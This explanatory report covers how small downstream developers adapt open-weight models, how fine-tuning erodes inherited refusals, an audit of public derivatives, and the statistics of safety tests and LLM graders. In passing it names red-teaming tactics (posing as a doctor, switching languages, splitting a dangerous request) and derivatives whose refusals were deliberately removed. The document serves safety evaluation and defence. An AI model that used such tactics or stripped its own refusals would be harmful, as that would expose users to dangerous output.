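# Transferring safety engineering know-how to downstream developers of open-weight models

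## Open-weight models and the people who adapt them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. A mid-sized language model has several billion of them. The organisation that trained and released the model is the upstream developer. A person or organisation that modifies a released model, or builds a product on one, is a downstream developer, and a modified model is a derivative.

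Releasing a model's weights does not by itself make it open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, writes in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that when a developer shares neither data nor code, its design decisions become everyone else's defaults. A downstream developer therefore usually cannot look up what dangerous material the model learned from, or exactly how the upstream team taught it to decline a request.

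### Ways of changing a model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task, field or language. The developer supplies example questions with the desired answers, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. Adjusting every weight takes far more memory than running the model, so small teams often use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

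A single weight matrix W in a model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices, B (4,096 rows by 16 columns) and A (16 rows by 4,096 columns). The model then computes with W + BA. Together B and A hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many as W, and training changes only these numbers. The resulting file, called an adapter, works only with the model it corrects and might take up a hundred megabytes, compared with sixteen gigabytes for the model.

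Some derivatives are made without further training. Quantization stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and merging combines the weights of two or more models into one.

Developers often also release a guard model and a model card with a model. A guard model is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. A model card is a document published alongside the weights. According to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), it can cover, among other things, the model's purpose, training data, test results, intended use, limitations and possible biases.

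### A help line for a clinic

Suppose a five-person software firm in Mombasa wants to build a help line for a local clinic. Patients will write in Swahili or English about opening hours, vaccinations and medicines.

The firm goes to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and picks an eight-billion-parameter chat model from a big foreign company. The licence allows commercial use, and the model runs on one graphics card. An engineer reads the model card and learns that the upstream developer tested the model against harmful requests in English.

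The clinic hands over 3,000 old exchanges between nurses and patients. The engineers strip out the names and train a LoRA adapter overnight on a rented processor, for a few dollars. A nurse then marks the new model's answers to 200 exchanges they kept out of the training. Most of the answers are good, so on accuracy alone the product is ready.

Nobody has yet tested the model's safety. In every one of those 3,000 exchanges a nurse is helping someone, so the model has been trained only to answer, never to decline, and even harmless fine-tuning like this can weaken the refusals that the upstream developer trained in. To find out whether it has, the firm needs a safety evaluation, which is a repeatable test that scores the model's behaviour on a fixed set of risky and harmless prompts. Suppose the engineers write 100 requests that the help line should decline, such as how to forge a prescription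 for an opioid, and 100 harmless ones that look alarming, such as a mother asking how much paracetamol is dangerous for a two-year-old. If the model carries out 12 of the harmful requests and refuses 9 of the harmless ones, its harmful-compliance rate is 12 per cent and its over-refusal rate is 9 per cent. On a clinic's help line, refusing to answer the mother could well be the most serious mistake in the set.

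A fixed test catches only the faults its writers thought of, so developers also do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find and fix its faults. Here a colleague might spend a day posing as a doctor, switching language mid-sentence, or asking for something dangerous in small pieces. The firm can then add well-judged refusals and careful answers to its training data and train the model again. This is called safety fine-tuning, and it is meant to make a model decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The firm can also download a guard model, but someone has to choose how suspicious a message must look before the guard blocks it, and check that the guard can read Swahili.

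Finally, the engineers quantize the model to fit the clinic's computer and rerun the tests, because less precise weights can behave differently. They then write a model card and upload the adapter. Six weeks later, a contractor in Dar es Salaam downloads the adapter and trains it further for a chain of pharmacies.

None of this required anyone's permission, and the training was easy because a public script can do it. There is no script for deciding which requests to test, which language to test them in, or how much harmful compliance a clinic can tolerate, and those decisions were harder.

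### What the upstream developer gives up

A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can monitor how people use the model, cut off a customer, add filters, and quickly replace the model for everyone if it finds a fault. It loses most of this control when it publishes the weights. As the UK AI Security Institute explains in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, anyone can then share and modify the model without oversight, and the developer cannot roll the release back. The developer can stop offering the download, which slows the spread, or publish a safer replacement, but copies already on other people's machines will keep working.

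Suppose the foreign company finds, some months later, that its model gives wrong children's doses when a question takes a certain form, and publishes a corrected version. To benefit from the correction, the firm in Mombasa has to hear about it, retrain its adapter on the new weights and repeat its tests. If it does none of this, the fault stays in the help line and continues to affect the pharmacies.

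Upstream developers still have considerable influence before release. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, with the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that removing harmful material from the training data was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. This is a real gain against someone who wants a weapon, but it does little for the clinic, whose model needs to know about overdoses and handle the subject well. The institute's researchers also note that anyone can easily switch off an external safeguard such as a content filter, but they still see value in releasing one with a model, partly because downstream developers can build it into their products. This depends on the developer wanting the safeguard and knowing how to set it up.

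In practice, each downstream developer becomes responsible for safety, whatever the law in its country requires, because nobody else can see what that developer changed or whom its product serves.

### How many derivatives there are, and what they descend from

Erfan and colleagues collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face for their 2026 snapshot. The total had passed three million by 1 December, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of the platform's autumn survey. These records include both original and derivative models, and cover image, speech and classification models as well as language models.

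Most of them are rarely used. Only 97,940 of the records in the snapshot, about 3.3 per cent, had more than 100 downloads. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese report by 腾讯科技 on Hugging Face's summer survey, says that just 1.5 per cent of model repositories, roughly 44,000, accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. So the models whose safety matters to many people other than their makers probably number in the tens of thousands, which is far more manageable than three million. Downloads are only a rough guide, however, because automated systems inflate them and a help line that serves thousands of patients may use a model it downloaded once.

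*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models, using the labels in which uploaders name a parent model. One tree starts from Granite 3.1, a language model by IBM, and has 146 derivatives. Granite had eighteen direct children, of which five were fine-tuned versions and thirteen were quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, yet the tree ran to five generations. Across the full dataset, too, fine-tuned models were far likelier than adapters or quantized copies to have further descendants. A developer working in the fourth or fifth generation inherits the choices of several teams and may never have looked at the original model's documents.

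Laufer and colleagues found that two models derived from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, so the finding suggests that downstream developers tend to make the same kinds of change. Base models often list many languages, while their derivatives list one or a few, most often English, and have shorter model cards. The licence changed in 15 per cent of some 320,000 parent–child pairs, usually to looser terms and at times apparently in breach of the parent's licence. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement. Derivatives that change it most often adopt the Apache or MIT licence, neither of which has such clauses.

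These findings rely on what uploaders declared. A model whose page no longer lists Swahili may still answer in Swahili, and a derivative does not appear in any family tree if its maker never named the parent model. The study also did not measure whether derivatives still refuse the requests their parent models refused.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) treats about 1,500 mainline language models as the foundation of the field, and a handful of families dominate even those. The largest is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's August 2026 report, gives 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times the figure for Meta, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. New Qwen derivatives were arriving at 180 to 210 a day. At that rate the count would pass 170,000 before December, and 凤凰网 reports more than 170,000. Alibaba claims over 300,000, according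 to Fortune (2026). The gap probably comes from different counting rules. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 when it included every model with the Qwen tag.

This concentration mostly helps safety know-how spread, although it would spread upstream developers' mistakes just as widely. If three or four of these developers published better instructions and tools with their models, the improvements could reach a large share of all derivatives.

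### Who does the adapting

Downstream developers range "from bedroom tinkerers to large global firms", according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). Hugging Face reports that models by independent or unaffiliated developers rose from 17 per cent of downloads before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, while industry models fell from around 70 per cent to roughly 37. The figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues' study of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They measure whose models people download, not how many developers of each kind exist, but they show that hobbyists and small collectives are not marginal. Many of them quantize and repackage other people's models. The third-largest source of derivatives in the August count was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized copies and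 versions ready for fine-tuning.

More than 30 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American firms by revenue, also have verified accounts on the platform, and start-ups often use an open model as their default component. Universities and other public bodies both train and adapt models. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. It also describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In 2025, South Korea named five organisations to produce competitive domestic models. Hugging Face notes that open models appeal to governments partly because governments can fine-tune them on local data under their own law.

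### Foreign models in both directions

Open-weight models no longer flow mainly from American laboratories to everyone else, so safety know-how may not flow that way either. Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, Meta's open-weight family, as Meinhardt and colleagues recount. But by September 2025, 63 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. 腾讯科技 reports that in the first seven months of 2026, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released were fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise converted versions of Chinese ones.

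On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation of this dependence. Its scope included the models' origin and training and how companies acquire them (announcement, House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The chairs wrote the report to argue for an American alternative, but its account of what companies do is still valuable because it draws on internal records and written answers from the firms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses choose these models because they are inexpensive, customisable and competitive with leading American systems.

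IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes three companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of the customised models summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls daily. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it.

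Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had paid none of them. Without a contract, the companies have no support desk to call, and the developers have no obligation to warn them about faults. Anything the companies know about testing a Qwen model must have come from their own staff, published documents and tools, or someone else they hired. The firm in Mombasa is in the same position with its foreign supplier, and it has five people and no security department.

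That leaves two questions. Do small teams and developers in other countries repeatedly use know-how in red-teaming, safety evaluation and safety fine-tuning, or do they only recognise the terms? Where the know-how fails to spread, what limits it: missing documents, tools that do not fit the language or the product, skills that nobody has managed to write down, or a lack of reason to spend the time?

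## What fine-tuning does to inherited safety

The firm in Mombasa trained its help line only on harmless exchanges. Refusals often do not survive even this kind of training, so the firm cannot rely on inheriting the upstream developer's safety work and needs know-how of its own. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday questions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses. Another team got a similar result with school mathematics problems. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), who recount this history in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of the problem.

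Customers who fine-tune a closed model get some help keeping it safe. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model complied with harmful requests less often than before, and the service's log recorded a safety evaluation, so OpenAI was probably adding safeguards. Nobody adds them for a developer who fine-tunes downloaded weights on a rented processor.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

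One explanation for this fragility is that safety training is shallow. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens already written. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites earlier work that traces much of the fragility to the first few tokens. Once a reply opens with "I can't", the rest of the refusal tends to follow, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening.

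Suppose a model answers a request for a forged prescription by opening with a refusal 95 per cent of the time and with a helpful phrase 5 per cent of the time, so the odds of refusal are 19 to 1. The model computes these odds from a score for each possible opening. If fine-tuning lowers the refusal's score by 3 relative to the helpful phrase's, the odds shrink by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the model refuses slightly less than half the time. Fine-tuning on three thousand examples that all open helpfully shifts the scores in this direction, even if the model can still identify the request as harmful.

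Stock phrases seem to make refusals easier to lose in fine-tuning. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1 per cent of the ordinary replies, whereas half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". The team then trained a model to answer harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence about something else, and it learned both almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. A refusal learned this way is close to a memorised line and has little connection to what is wrong with the request.

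Refusals written for each request did better than stock refusals, though perhaps by less than one would hope. In one of the team's tests, on Qwen2.5-7B, further training on harmless data raised the share of harmful answers from 28.8 to 58.7 per cent with tailored refusals and from 49.3 to 74.8 per cent with stock ones. The model with tailored refusals was safer both before and after this training, but the training did about as much damage to it as to the other model.

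How closely the safety data resembles the task data also affects how well safety training survives fine-tuning. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) started from a Llama model without safety training so that they could choose the safety examples themselves. They ranked the examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to those of the later task data. They then trained one version of the model to refuse using the most similar examples and another using the least similar. After both were trained on harmless tasks, the first version's harmfulness score was 3 to 7 percentage points higher, meaning it was less safe. The gap reached 10.33 points in one case where the team had also mixed safety examples into the task data. They attribute this to the narrow range of safety examples close to the task, which teach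 refusals that weaken when task training changes the same parts of the model.

The amount of safety data had a larger effect than its similarity to the fine-tuning data. After training on Alpaca, the harmfulness score was 32 per cent for the model with the full set of some 7,800 safety examples, around 42 per cent for models with 5,000 and around 50 per cent for models with 1,000. A downstream developer can do little with either finding, because upstream developers do not usually publish their safety data. Hsiung and colleagues advise upstream developers to keep it confidential, since an attacker could choose training data to match it. That is reasonable advice against attackers, but it also prevents the clinic's engineers from checking how similar the nurses' answers are to the examples that taught their model to refuse.

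Other research suggests that certain middle layers produce much of a model's refusal behavior. The model's internal activity also tends to shift in a characteristic direction when it receives a harmful request, and fine-tuning can rotate that direction. Han and Takahashi measured the rotation as the cosine of the angle between a chat model's refusal direction and a derivative's, where 1 means no change, and found values from 0.18 to 1.00 among small Llama derivatives. But the cosine was a poor predictor of overall safety losses. Its rank correlation with them was only about −0.23 across twelve small models, and a derivative with a cosine of 0.97 had one of the worst drops in safety. Drift in these layers may well be part of the cause, but a developer could not tell from measuring it whether the refusals still work.

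### An audit of public derivatives

Most of these experiments used models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, instead downloaded derivatives that other people had published. They mainly wanted to test a patch that restores lost refusals, but the audit they ran first is valuable in itself.

Researchers tested seven derivatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and four of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B on 15 public test sets. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on safety, resistance to misuse for cyberattacks, acceptance of harmless requests, and general ability. The safety score is 100 minus the harmful-compliance rate, averaged over five test sets that include deliberate attempts to trick the model. Meta's chat model scored only 55.8 on safety, so it often complied with harmful requests even without further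 fine-tuning.

The table gives each derivative's change, in points, from the upstream developer's chat model. Negative numbers are losses.

| Derivative | Trained for | Safety | Acceptance of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | content safety | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | programming | −3.1 | +12.6 |
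| CyberXP Agent | assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | removing refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | calling software functions | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Russian-language chat | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | following instructions, on a "harm" dataset | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | screening messages | +0.5 | −23.0 |
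| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | calling software functions | +18.5 | −29.7 |

The seven Llama derivatives lost an average of 3.1 points of safety. Han and Takahashi report 4.9 because they count Meta's base model, which had not yet been instruction-trained, as an eighth derivative, and it scored worst.

The Qwen group shows no average loss only because one function-calling model refused far more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The other three lost 5.2 points on average. All four accepted fewer harmless requests than Alibaba's chat model did, although DynaGuard is a guard model that nobody would deploy for chat. If the clinic's help line also began refusing more of everything, it would turn away more parents with questions about paracetamol, yet its score would improve on a test made up only of harmful requests.

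Larger models were no more predictable. Safety scores rose by an average of 1.4 points across four derivatives of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and fell by an average of 2.3 points across four derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. One Llama derivative, trained to solve programming puzzles, lost 13.3 points, while a guard model from Nvidia gained 11.9.

Of the nineteen derivatives, twelve lost safety, five of them by more than 5 points, and seven gained. Han and Takahashi picked well-documented models with varied purposes, some of them deliberately unsafe, so these proportions are not estimates for Hugging Face as a whole. They do show that erosion is common, uneven and hard to predict. Training on code looks like a warning sign, since two of the three largest losses were in coding models, but other coding models lost only 3 or 4 points. Whether the model card mentioned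 safety was also a poor guide to how much safety a model lost.

### What explains the 14-point loss

The Llama model that its developer fine-tuned for safety, using a dataset Nvidia publishes for that purpose, has the worst safety result in the table. The explanation is more mundane than safety fine-tuning backfiring badly.

Meta publishes Llama-3.2-1B in two versions. The plain version is trained to continue text, and the Instruct version is also trained to answer questions and decline harmful requests. Han and Takahashi compared every Llama derivative with the Instruct version. But the card for *Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO*, last updated in November 2025, lists the plain version as the model's parent, and so does the maker's training script, *llama 3.2 safe finetuning*, so the model had no refusals to lose. Compared with the plain version, it scored 3.3 points better.

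Han and Takahashi's measurements confirm this by showing how far one block of weights in a middle layer differed from the Instruct version. The difference was 18.3 per cent for Meta's plain model, for code-instruct, and for the Aegis derivative, whose adapter did not touch that block. Featherless' *llama-3.2-1b-code-instruct* (2025) also lists the plain version as code-instruct's parent. The other five Llama derivatives differed by between 0.9 and 3.8 per cent, which suggests that they descend from the Instruct version. Their safety fell by an average of 0.9 points. The audit therefore contains much less evidence of erosion in small Llama models than the headline figure implies. The large losses among Qwen and eight-billion-parameter Llama derivatives are better evidence.

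The Aegis model is still a good example of missing know-how. Its maker cared about safety and trained the model on 500 examples from a suitable dataset, which took about 40 minutes on a free processor. In the model card, the maker claims enhanced "safety awareness" but gives no measurements, and the sample outputs section is still marked as coming soon. When asked for Pikachu's birthday in the audit, the model replied with a question about the next full moon. Rambling like this may explain part of its low safety score, because on one of the five test sets the judges had to count any reply that wasn't a clear refusal as harmful compliance. Someone with a little experience would have started from the Instruct version, and ten minutes of test questions would have exposed the problem.

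### How far to trust one test run

The audit's scores are a coarse measure of safety. The Abliterated model lost only 1.9 points, even though someone had deliberately removed its refusals. An eight-billion-parameter Llama that its maker describes as uncensored scored 3.8 points safer than Meta's version. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and in a check of some 276,000 answers, all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent. Every model also received the same standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which a real product may lack. Differences of two or three points therefore mean very little, though differences of thirteen are harder to dismiss.

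Fraser and colleagues tested this kind of instability by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, after removing any questions related to safety. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which sets chance details such as the order of the examples. Then they put 440 unsafe requests to each model. After four passes through Dolly, two Llama models that differed only in their seed carried out 73 per cent and 82 per cent of the requests.

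Results also varied when the team tested a single model several times, usually more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned Llama model, asked to write something cruel about Asian students, scolded the user in one run and produced racist abuse in another. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is, made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

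Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their footnotes link to the base versions. Some of the rise in harmful compliance they report may therefore come from the models learning to answer questions at all, rather than losing their tendency to refuse. The variation between identical runs is a problem whichever versions they used.

The firm in Mombasa tested its model on 100 harmful requests, and the model carried out 12 of them. Even if the model always gave the same answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 20 per cent, given such a small sample. If the firm retrains the model and the count rises to 18, the new version may be worse, or the rise may be due to chance. Repeating the test several times at the temperature the product will use reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers, and writing more requests reduces the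 effect of which requests happened to be chosen. Both take little computing time. The harder part is that someone has to read the answers, or check a judge model that reads them, and has to know that a single score is not enough.

### Fine-tuning that kept the refusals

Careful training can avoid the loss, at least on some tasks. The best result comes from Hsiung and colleagues, who trained a Llama model to summarise chat conversations. Training raised its harmfulness score from 3.33 per cent to 29.67 per cent. When they made safety examples 3 per cent of the training data, about 500 examples among 16,000 conversations, the score after training was 2.67 per cent and the summaries were just as good.

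The same recipe worked much less well on Alpaca's general questions and answers, where the harmfulness score still rose to 21.67 per cent. That fits Zhang and colleagues' view that adding safety examples does not reliably preserve safety. A more elaborate method kept the score on Alpaca to 3.67 per cent but made the model somewhat less useful in general. It ties the safety examples to a secret phrase, which the developer then inserts into every conversation. This could suit a company that runs its own service, but it would probably do little for the contractor in Dar es Salaam, who would download the adapter without the phrase.

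Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written itself, and training on these did far less damage to safety. This suggests that new content and style do more harm than training itself. A developer could also have the model rephrase the training answers in its own words, as long as someone checks that the facts haven't changed. The clinic could not rely only on answers the model wrote itself, because it is fine-tuning the model to teach it things the nurses know and it doesn't.

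For the firm in Mombasa, 3 per cent of 3,000 exchanges is 90 examples. A nurse and an engineer could probably write them in a few days, in both Swahili and English, if they knew to do so. But the help line's data consist of varied questions with helpful answers, so they resemble Alpaca more than chat summaries, and the firm should not count on the better result. It would have to run its tests before and after training, on both harmful and harmless requests, to find out which result it got.

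## The practices and how much of each can be written down

Testing the help line before and after training involves a dozen or so decisions, and the firm in Mombasa could look up only some of them. Part of the know-how is codified in datasets, scripts or guides that a stranger can follow. The rest is tacit knowledge, which skilled people learned by practice and cannot fully write down.

Governments have begun to codify the simpler practices. In early 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, asked for comments on a draft guide and wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". That July, government bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including Kenya, published the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).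 This guide explains well how to run an existing test, but it leaves out how to build one, how to interpret the results, and red-teaming, though the network may cover these later. It also leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should do first, which is probably what a five-person firm would most like to know.

### Building and running the test

The firm first has to choose which risks to test. Lists of possible harms are easy to find but hard to rank. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people in eight countries who build or reuse sets of prompts for red-teaming. One had chosen mostly requests for illegal advice, because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it. Most of the 22 were doctoral students and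 all had trained in computer science, so companies may work differently. Still, a small firm that downloads a public dataset would inherit its priorities. A general list would probably put weapons and hacking near the top, whereas a nurse would worry more about wrong doses for children.

The next step is to pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one that looks similar. A request for help forging an opioid prescription might go with a patient's question about renewing one. If the model refuses both, it may be reacting to the word "opioid".

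Public datasets save a lot of writing, but someone has to read them critically. For *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, checked 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a well-known study. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activity, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy; seven were borderline and two were fine. They point out that a model that answers such prompts looks unsafe even though it is behaving properly. Alvarado Garcia's interviewees had found similar problems. One removed 100 copyright prompts from a standard test set because he disagreed with their labels, and another found that most of the harmful actions in a popular dataset were rewordings of the same few.

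Test prompts may also differ from what users write. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts in the sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The firm has an advantage here because the clinic's 3,000 old exchanges show how its patients phrase things.

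Running the test is the easiest part to learn from a document. The International Network advises evaluators to try a small batch first, save every input and output, record the model version and settings, and read some of the answers themselves. Many faults are mundane, such as software wrapping prompts in the wrong chat format or loading a quantized copy that performs worse than the original. Evaluators can catch some of these faults by first running the upstream developer's model and comparing its score with a published one.

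The firm must also count failures the same way both times. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which researchers gave one attack method 392 tries at each prompt and scored the other on a single reply. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the first method had a large advantage even if it was no better.

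### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the firm wants to detect a rise in harmful compliance from 2 per cent before fine-tuning to 5 per cent after it. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the standard formula for the number of prompts per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, which is the risk of seeing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Filling in the rates gives:

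n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 585

With the firm's 100 harmful prompts, the same formula gives about a one in five chance of detecting the rise. The firm could reliably detect a rise from 2 per cent only if the rate reached about 12 per cent. It would need about 550 prompts per model to distinguish its own failure rate of 12 in 100 from a later rate of 18 in 100.

The tests that large laboratories favour are often too small as well. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent takes 4,670 prompts per model, but AdvBench, one of the most widely cited sets of harmful prompts, has only 520.

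A single score is just as uncertain. Suppose the model carries out two of 100 harmful requests. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit this result. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), a study of a different kind of AI fault, uses it because it works better than the usual approximation for rates near zero. With p as the observed rate and z = 1.96, it is:

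[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.02 and n = 100, this comes to (0.0392 ± 0.0335) ÷ 1.0384, or 0.55 per cent to 7.0 per cent. The usual approximation gives −0.7 to 4.7 per cent, which includes impossible negative failure rates. The range is wide because different failure rates can produce two failures in 100 prompts. A model that fails 7 per cent of the time will still fail two or fewer of 100 prompts about one time in forty, and one that fails half a per cent of the time will fail two or more about one time in eleven.

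Even if none of 100 prompts produces a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. According to Kaur, ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes 299 prompts with no failures.

Anyone can copy these formulas, but using them well takes some understanding. If the firm writes 60 requests and rewords each one ten ways, the resulting 600 prompts give far less information than 600 independent ones would, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the others. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten wordings and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 600 prompts give as much information as about 316 independent ones.

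Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed. The firm can then use McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the two models' results differ. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses it to compare ten guard models. In the best case, where the new model fails every prompt the old one failed and some more, about 260 prompts would be enough to detect the rise in failure rate from 2 to 5 per cent.

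Sound advice can also mislead someone who follows it literally. The International Network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of a test's items for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final score, to stop evaluators from adjusting the test until it gives the answer they want. A firm with 600 prompts would have only 120 to 180 left for the final score. The network notes in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers matter more, but a beginner could easily miss this.

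*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating the sample size in advance from the smallest difference that would matter clinically. No formula can determine whether a rise from 2 to 5 per cent is the right difference to look for, so the nurses would have to decide. They might accept a 2 per cent failure rate on forged prescriptions but not on children's doses.

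### Checking the grader

Running 585 prompts through two models produces 1,170 answers to judge, plus the answers to the harmless prompts. Most teams have another language model judge them. The standard precaution is to have a person label a sample of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, then compare the person's labels with those verdicts.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) shows how to check a grader against human labels. A person labelled 185 answers, and agreement with the grader on harmful compliance was 0.86 by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The researchers deliberately included extra harmful answers in the sample. If a model fails 2 per cent of the time, 185 random answers will contain about four failures, too few to show whether the grader catches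 them.

They also compared their grader with a model from another company. The two agreed on 95.2 per cent of 250 answers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.67. Most of the answers were harmless, and two graders that each flagged 8 per cent of them at random would agree about 85 per cent of the time. A beginner who saw only the 95 per cent figure would be too confident in the grader.

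Small grading errors matter a great deal when failures are rare. If a grader catches a share S of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share F of harmless ones, then, as Chouldechova and colleagues show, a model with a true rate p will on average appear to have this rate:

measured rate = S × p + F × (1 − p)

Suppose the grader catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. A true failure rate of 2 per cent is then measured as 6.7 per cent, and a true rate of 5 per cent as 9.25 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the first model's apparent failures are false alarms. The gap between the models shrinks from 3 points to about 2.5, while the measured rates vary more by chance, so the firm would need about 1,770 prompts per model instead of 585.

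The firm can estimate the true rate by solving the equation for it, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) supplies code for this. But the correction is risky if the grader makes different errors on the two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that applying one set of error rates to both can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence. Fine-tuning changes a model's style, and sometimes its coherence, so its effect on the grader is hard to predict. The safest course is to label answers from both versions by hand.

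Some judgements are also much harder for graders than others. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two AI graders assessed 140 answers. They agreed 94.9 per cent of the time on whether a model had complied, but gave the same harm score only 63 per cent of the time. Their scores were rarely more than a point apart. People also find severity hard to judge. Some of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees did not know how to classify a reply that began with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer. Another asked whether fictional instructions for a bomb should count as harmful when nobody could build anything from them.

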